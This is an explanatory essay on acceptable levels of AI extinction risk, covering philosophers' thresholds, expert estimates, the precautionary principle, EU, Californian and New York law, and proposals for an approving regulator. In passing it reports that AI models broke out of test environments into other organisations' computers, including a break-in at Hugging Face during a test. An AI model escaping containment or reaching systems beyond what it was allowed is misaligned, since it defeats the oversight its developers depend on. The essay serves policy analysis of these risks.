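Bostrom's even higher limit of 97% is based only on the life expectancy of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. Under an impersonal view, everyone who might live in the future would also count.

People alive now have different interests in when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom argues that those who are old, ill or poor should generally want it sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the best delay. A healthy young person in a rich country has more reason to wait. Grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom thinks young people's concern for their elders roughly cancels this out.

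Leaving out future people changes the result enormously, as Bostrom's earlier work shows. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future) by "one millionth of one percentage point" at no less than 100 million lives. About 62 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would be worthwhile on the 2013 figures if it cut the risk by 1 in 160 million. On the simplest assumptions of the 2026 paper, the same delay has to cut a 20% risk to about 18% to be worthwhile.

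Bostrom originally planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but he says in a preface to the online version that he set this aside for future work that "might never get done". Häggström finds the omission irresponsible in a paper that politicians may read. He would also want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence.

Counting future people raises serious objections. If humanity dies out, the people who might have lived never exist, so it is unclear who bears the loss. Kent admits this difficulty and suggests asking instead whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone and left a habitable planet. People who answer yes seem to value something beyond the lives of those who die, because the numbers killed are nearly the same.

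Someone who places a very high value on future generations could still support building superintelligence at some point. Bostrom argues that it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. If those dangers pose a risk of extinction every year, future people might be safer with superintelligence than without it. They would lose little from a fifty-year delay that made it much safer, but most people now over 40 would die before it arrived.

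### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, puts the acceptable chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he starts from one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, then lowers it because extinction would be much worse. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the human race would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

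His starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American target for reactor core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. But he treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, although it would kill millions of times as many people. The first choice makes his limit stricter, and the second makes it looser. The resulting limit allows 8 to 80 expected deaths a year worldwide, which is about as strict as the asteroid test but at least a million times looser than the 10^−15 that Kent derived from the waste rules.

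Russell's limit is easier to defend as a rough judgement than as a deduction from nuclear safety. A person could make it ten or a hundred times looser without changing what follows from it, because published estimates of the risk from AI are so much higher. The 2025 article gives estimates from three company leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic: 25%
- Elon Musk: 20%
- Sundar Pichai of Google: 10%

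Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The executives didn't give yearly figures, but his multiple is about right if their estimates cover the next 30 years. A 10% risk over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, or 350,000 times his looser limit. A 25% risk over the same period is nearly a million times the limit. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he accused the companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. One bullet in six chambers is a 17% chance of death, which falls within the executives' range.

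### Do the experts' estimates mean anything?

Compton's figure of three in a million shows why a number shouldn't be trusted just because a famous scientist gave it. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, and people who give one rarely explain how they arrived at it. Russell himself says he doesn't know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25% comes from, only that it is Acemoglu's best guess.

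The estimates also measure different things. Some are about extinction and others about "catastrophic harm", which could include a disaster that most people survive. Only some specify a time period. Executives may have mixed motives, since calling a product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Because these people read each other's work and talk to one another, their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their estimates independently.

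These are good reasons not to treat 25% as a measurement, but they don't show that the risk is small. The forecasters Noetel cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Even the lower figure is about 1 in 3,700 a year, roughly 27,000 times Russell's looser limit.

Even a firm sceptic has trouble meeting that limit. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the worried experts are right, and no danger at all if they are wrong. If the experts say 10% over 30 years, the sceptic's own estimate should be:

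1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 over 30 years, or about 1 in 300,000 a year

That is over 300 times Russell's limit. To meet it, a person has to be almost certain that AI cannot cause extinction. Bethe was that certain about the atmosphere, but he had a physical argument, and nobody has produced an equally good one about AI systems more capable than people.

The sceptic can reply that this calculation could justify banning any new technology. Somebody could imagine a disaster that the technology might cause, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of it happening would be enough for a ban. This is a strong reply, and it means that a threat needs some evidence before anyone includes it in the calculation.

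Estimates of the risk matter more under Jones's approach. With γ at 2 or 3, a 10% or 25% risk is too high if AI brings only wealth, but barely acceptable if it also halves the death rate. Whether the true risk is 25% or 35% could then determine whether it is acceptable.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have long applied the precautionary principle to dangers that are hard to measure. It is roughly the idea that people should act against a serious threat before science has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, goes further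 by calling for precautions even if cause and effect are not fully established, and by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Both ideas have been applied to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists disagree about the threat to humanity, international law could in theory require precautionary regulation, whereas opponents treat the same disagreement as a reason to wait. Russell said in a statement to the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe.

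The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He calls the principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The principle forbids building superintelligence, which might kill everyone, but it also forbids a ban, which might deprive millions of patients of a cure. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually looking at only one of the dangers.

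Sunstein's objection works well against a rule that forbids anything that could cause harm. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which only rules out one excuse for inaction. But the Rio version sets no standard for how much precaution is enough, so it can't be used to decide whether to build a particular system.

### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a version between these two in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He started from a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious to use for every decision. Suppose one investment pays either 7 or 6, and another pays either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, although the second could pay twice as much and at worst pays only slightly less.

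Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. People cannot know the probabilities, or can know them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

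AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities. Anyone who dismisses the experts' figures as meaningless is giving a reason to apply Gardiner's rule.

The threat from AI also seems realistic enough to consider, though people will disagree about this. Killer strangelets were only speculation, and theory gave good reasons to reject it. AI models, however, have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. These incidents fall far short of killing everyone, but they show that developers cannot yet reliably control what they build.

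Extinction is unacceptable, but a ban on superintelligence also needs an acceptable worst case, and it may not have one. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. Humanity would also still face the risks of nuclear war and engineered diseases without a superintelligence to help. If extinction is a realistic outcome of both options, maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Supporters of maximin would have to show that a pause makes extinction too unlikely to count as realistic, or go back to comparing probabilities.

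The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Jones's figures suggest that comfortable people should care fairly little about more wealth, but they could reasonably care a great deal about a cure for cancer or ageing, and people in poverty could care a great deal about both money and medicine. A ban limited to superintelligence comes closer to meeting the condition than a ban on all AI, because narrower systems could still help find new drugs. It would come closer still if those systems could deliver most of the medical gains Bostrom hopes for, but nobody knows whether they can.

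*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices in navigation capture people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does. A ship's captain may slow down in fog, keep further from the rocks or post a lookout, and it makes little sense to rank these by strength. AI companies have similar choices, such as testing a model for longer or giving it to fewer people.

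*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution even when the probabilities are known exactly, arguing that people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes without ignoring everything else. On this view, someone could accept a small risk of extinction for a large enough gain in health and lifespan, but would demand much better odds than Bostrom's 97% formula requires.

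## What does the law demand of AI developers?

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States sets a numerical limit on risk like HSE's 1 in 10,000. The European Union bans some uses of AI and leaves developers to judge the risk of most others. California and New York mainly require the largest developers to publish how they judge risk. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises.

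### What Europe bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain uses of AI however useful they are. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* lists social scoring, some kinds of predictive policing, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and manipulating people with techniques they don't notice. The Act also bars police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing persons or stopping a terrorist attack.

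These bans have applied since February 2025. Two more took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. They cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

Teichmann compares the banned uses to the top region of HSE's scheme, where no safeguard could make the risk acceptable. The legislators made that value judgement themselves. Because they banned uses rather than levels of ability, the list doesn't stop a company from training a more capable model.

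### "Judged to be acceptable"

The Act classes other uses as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets credit and helping to run a power grid. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers of these systems to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable".

The article doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice it will usually be the developer, because most developers of stand-alone systems may certify their own compliance. They must test each system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which should stop them from choosing a limit after seeing the result, but they also define the thresholds. Teichmann points out that the Act gives no figures for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. If a recruitment program wrongly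 rejects 6% of qualified women and 5% of qualified men, the developer has to decide whether that gap is acceptable.

It is also unclear how far developers must go in reducing the risk. Suppose a program decides which hospital patients doctors should see first, and more safety work on it would cost €3 million and prevent harm worth €1 million. The answer depends on the standard:

- **Ordinary cost-benefit test:** the developer may skip the work.
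- **ALARP:** the developer must do the work unless a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.
- **As far as possible:** the developer must do the work, and would have to do it even for €300 million.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable because there is always one more precaution to take. Europe had already applied the phrase to medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a safety standard that treated the phrase as roughly equivalent to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and the revised standard left no room for "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then said it was unclear when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants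 advised their clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document, which encouraged companies to hide their reasoning.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted developers to do what is reasonable. Courts in negligence cases ask how likely and severe a harm was, how burdensome a precaution would have been, and how much it would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths but make cars nearly useless. By the same reasoning, if a system does little good, its risk may be unacceptable even after the developer has taken every possible precaution.

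The case for the stricter reading is that "reasonable" lets companies settle doubtful questions in their own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this concern seriously, and their own example supports it. In early 2023, Google responded to competition from OpenAI by saying it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. They answer that developers should give risks more weight than costs and resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, as ALARP requires. They also want regulators and the people who would bear the risk to help decide what is acceptable.

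The final text settles less than either side wanted. Developers must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", which, read literally, still makes cost irrelevant. But the article covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate, and requires only "appropriate" measures. Teichmann reads this wording as ALARP, while other lawyers read it as an ordinary cost-benefit test. ALARP seems the most sensible reading, since it takes cost into account but favours safety, though no court has yet decided between the two.

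No court will apply most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems soon, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has delayed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that EU safety law already covers.

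### Europe's code for general-purpose models

Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

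Under the code, each company writes its own criteria for accepting risk. For each of the main systemic risks, it must define measurable tiers based at least on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies must also add safety margins in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail. For example, a company that expects users to find new abilities in a model after release should act before its tests show that the model has reached a dangerous tier.

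If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not develop, release or use the model any further until it has made the risk acceptable. It may have to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw a model already on sale, and then reassess the risk. This rule is stricter than the one in most company policies, but the company still sets the limit for acceptable risk itself.

Such limits can differ greatly between companies. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of policies from 2025 found that xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. At that rate, someone who kept trying would probably get an answer soon. Meta's policy was to stop development if a model could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count.

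Unlike the companies' own policies, the code is backed by a regulator, the EU's AI Office, which can ask for a company's documents and test its models. The office's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and according to ComplexDiscovery, the Digital Omnibus left that date unchanged. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers don't need its approval before they release one.

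### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, but most of the duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

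| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| **Reporting a serious incident** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| **Who receives reports** | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |
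| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Bar on releasing a model** | None | In the original bill, but removed |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. It would have been the most explicit limit on acceptable risk in American AI law, but it was vague. A developer would have had to guess what a court would later call unreasonable, and almost any risk looks unreasonable after a disaster.

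Both laws require disclosure, and both allow a company to be fined for breaking the promises in its own framework. But the company writes those promises, so it can lower its legal risk by promising less. California lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Readers can then see that a company has weakened a limit, but the state can't make it restore the old one.

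OpenAI backed the California law in August 2026 and asked that it also require developers to monitor models during development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for that change because it happened during a test.

### The promises made at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to set up internal controls, give their staff enough authority to enforce them, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results.

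The accord has no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other, since "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". Companies do have a stake in avoiding harm, and OpenAI is facing a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball. But a company can lose at most what it is worth, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that to everyone else.

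Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, under the signed accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". They also report that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

In early December the White House published deadlines for the companies to hire their auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold the first board review. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but the accord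 does not set a level of risk to check the models against.

### A regulator that could block a release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs in the United States. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the regulator could require developers to have their models tested and audited, and could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet the standard for public safety.

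In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with several options. Developers would have to assess four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would examine the developer's models, read the uncensored version of its risk report, and publish a review. If the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

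Much of the framework aims to keep the agency from overreaching. Legislators could allow it to act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own opinion of a model. They could also require it to go to court for each penalty. With both limits, the evaluator would in effect decide what risk is acceptable, because the framework doesn't define "significant".

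Companies would then have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless. Anthropic suggests the government could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. That would probably help, as long as there were enough good evaluators.

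The United States has no such regulator. Congress has passed no law on the subject and, according to Duball, is at an impasse. Anthropic wants the states to keep their own laws unless Congress passes one at least as strong as Anthropic's proposed framework.

### The case against approval

Opponents of requiring regulatory approval argue that regulators get blamed for harm they allow but not for good they prevent. Suppose an AI system that gives medical advice would save 100 lives a year and cause ten deaths. If an official approves it, the families of the ten can demand her resignation. If she refuses, 100 people die without anyone knowing that the system would have saved them. She will be tempted to refuse, even though approval would save a net 90 lives a year.

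Economists have long made this complaint about drug regulation. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs worked, and the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. His critics replied that many of the drugs that never reached the market would have done little good.

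Regulators are biased towards caution, but this can change. In 1988 AIDS patients protested outside the FDA's headquarters about how long new treatments took, and the agency went on to approve such drugs faster. Officials may even be biased towards approval when the danger is a rare catastrophe. An official who approves a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster will almost certainly escape blame, because the disaster is so unlikely. If she refuses, the company and its customers will complain at once.

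A second objection is that standards are premature. Europe postponed its high-risk rules so that the standards could be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Anthropic concedes that a "mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". OpenAI wrote its first framework in 2023, replaced it in April 2025 and was rewriting it again by August 2026, so a law that copied any version would soon have been outdated.

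This is a good reason not to write detailed technical limits into a statute, but regulators can start without them. American officials licensed nuclear power stations for more than 25 years before they adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. They reviewed each design and required features such as a containment building, then revised their rules as they learned. They made mistakes, and the Three Mile Island accident happened under their supervision, but the containment building there kept in most of the radioactive material.

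The third objection is that rival countries will not wait. Trump describes AI as a race between the United States and China with no "second place". If American companies must wait six months for approval and Chinese companies don't, the most capable models may come from developers that the US government cannot inspect. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba in 2025, which makes the worry more serious.

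How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump as saying that the United States is "leading by a lot", and a country with a long lead has time for some checks. Rival countries can also cooperate on a narrow problem, as the United States and China did in September 2026 when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Regulators of a large market can also set conditions for foreign companies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. But only an international agreement could stop a foreign government from using a dangerous model at home.

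### Why developers should not decide alone

Somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable, and without a regulator the developer will do it. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that the risks fall on everybody, so private companies "must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough.'" They point out that governments stopped letting food and drug makers be the sole judges of their own products. They think governments, academics and civil society groups should help set the thresholds as well as check whether companies respect them.

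Developers can reply that they understand their models better than any official does. Trump made a similar point about the accord, saying it is hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Such expertise is a reason to make developers do the testing, as drug companies do, but not to let them accept a risk for people who never consented to it.

Developers also judge risk under pressure. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord, when no American law required it to. A regulator would matter most when a company in that position decided to continue the rollout.
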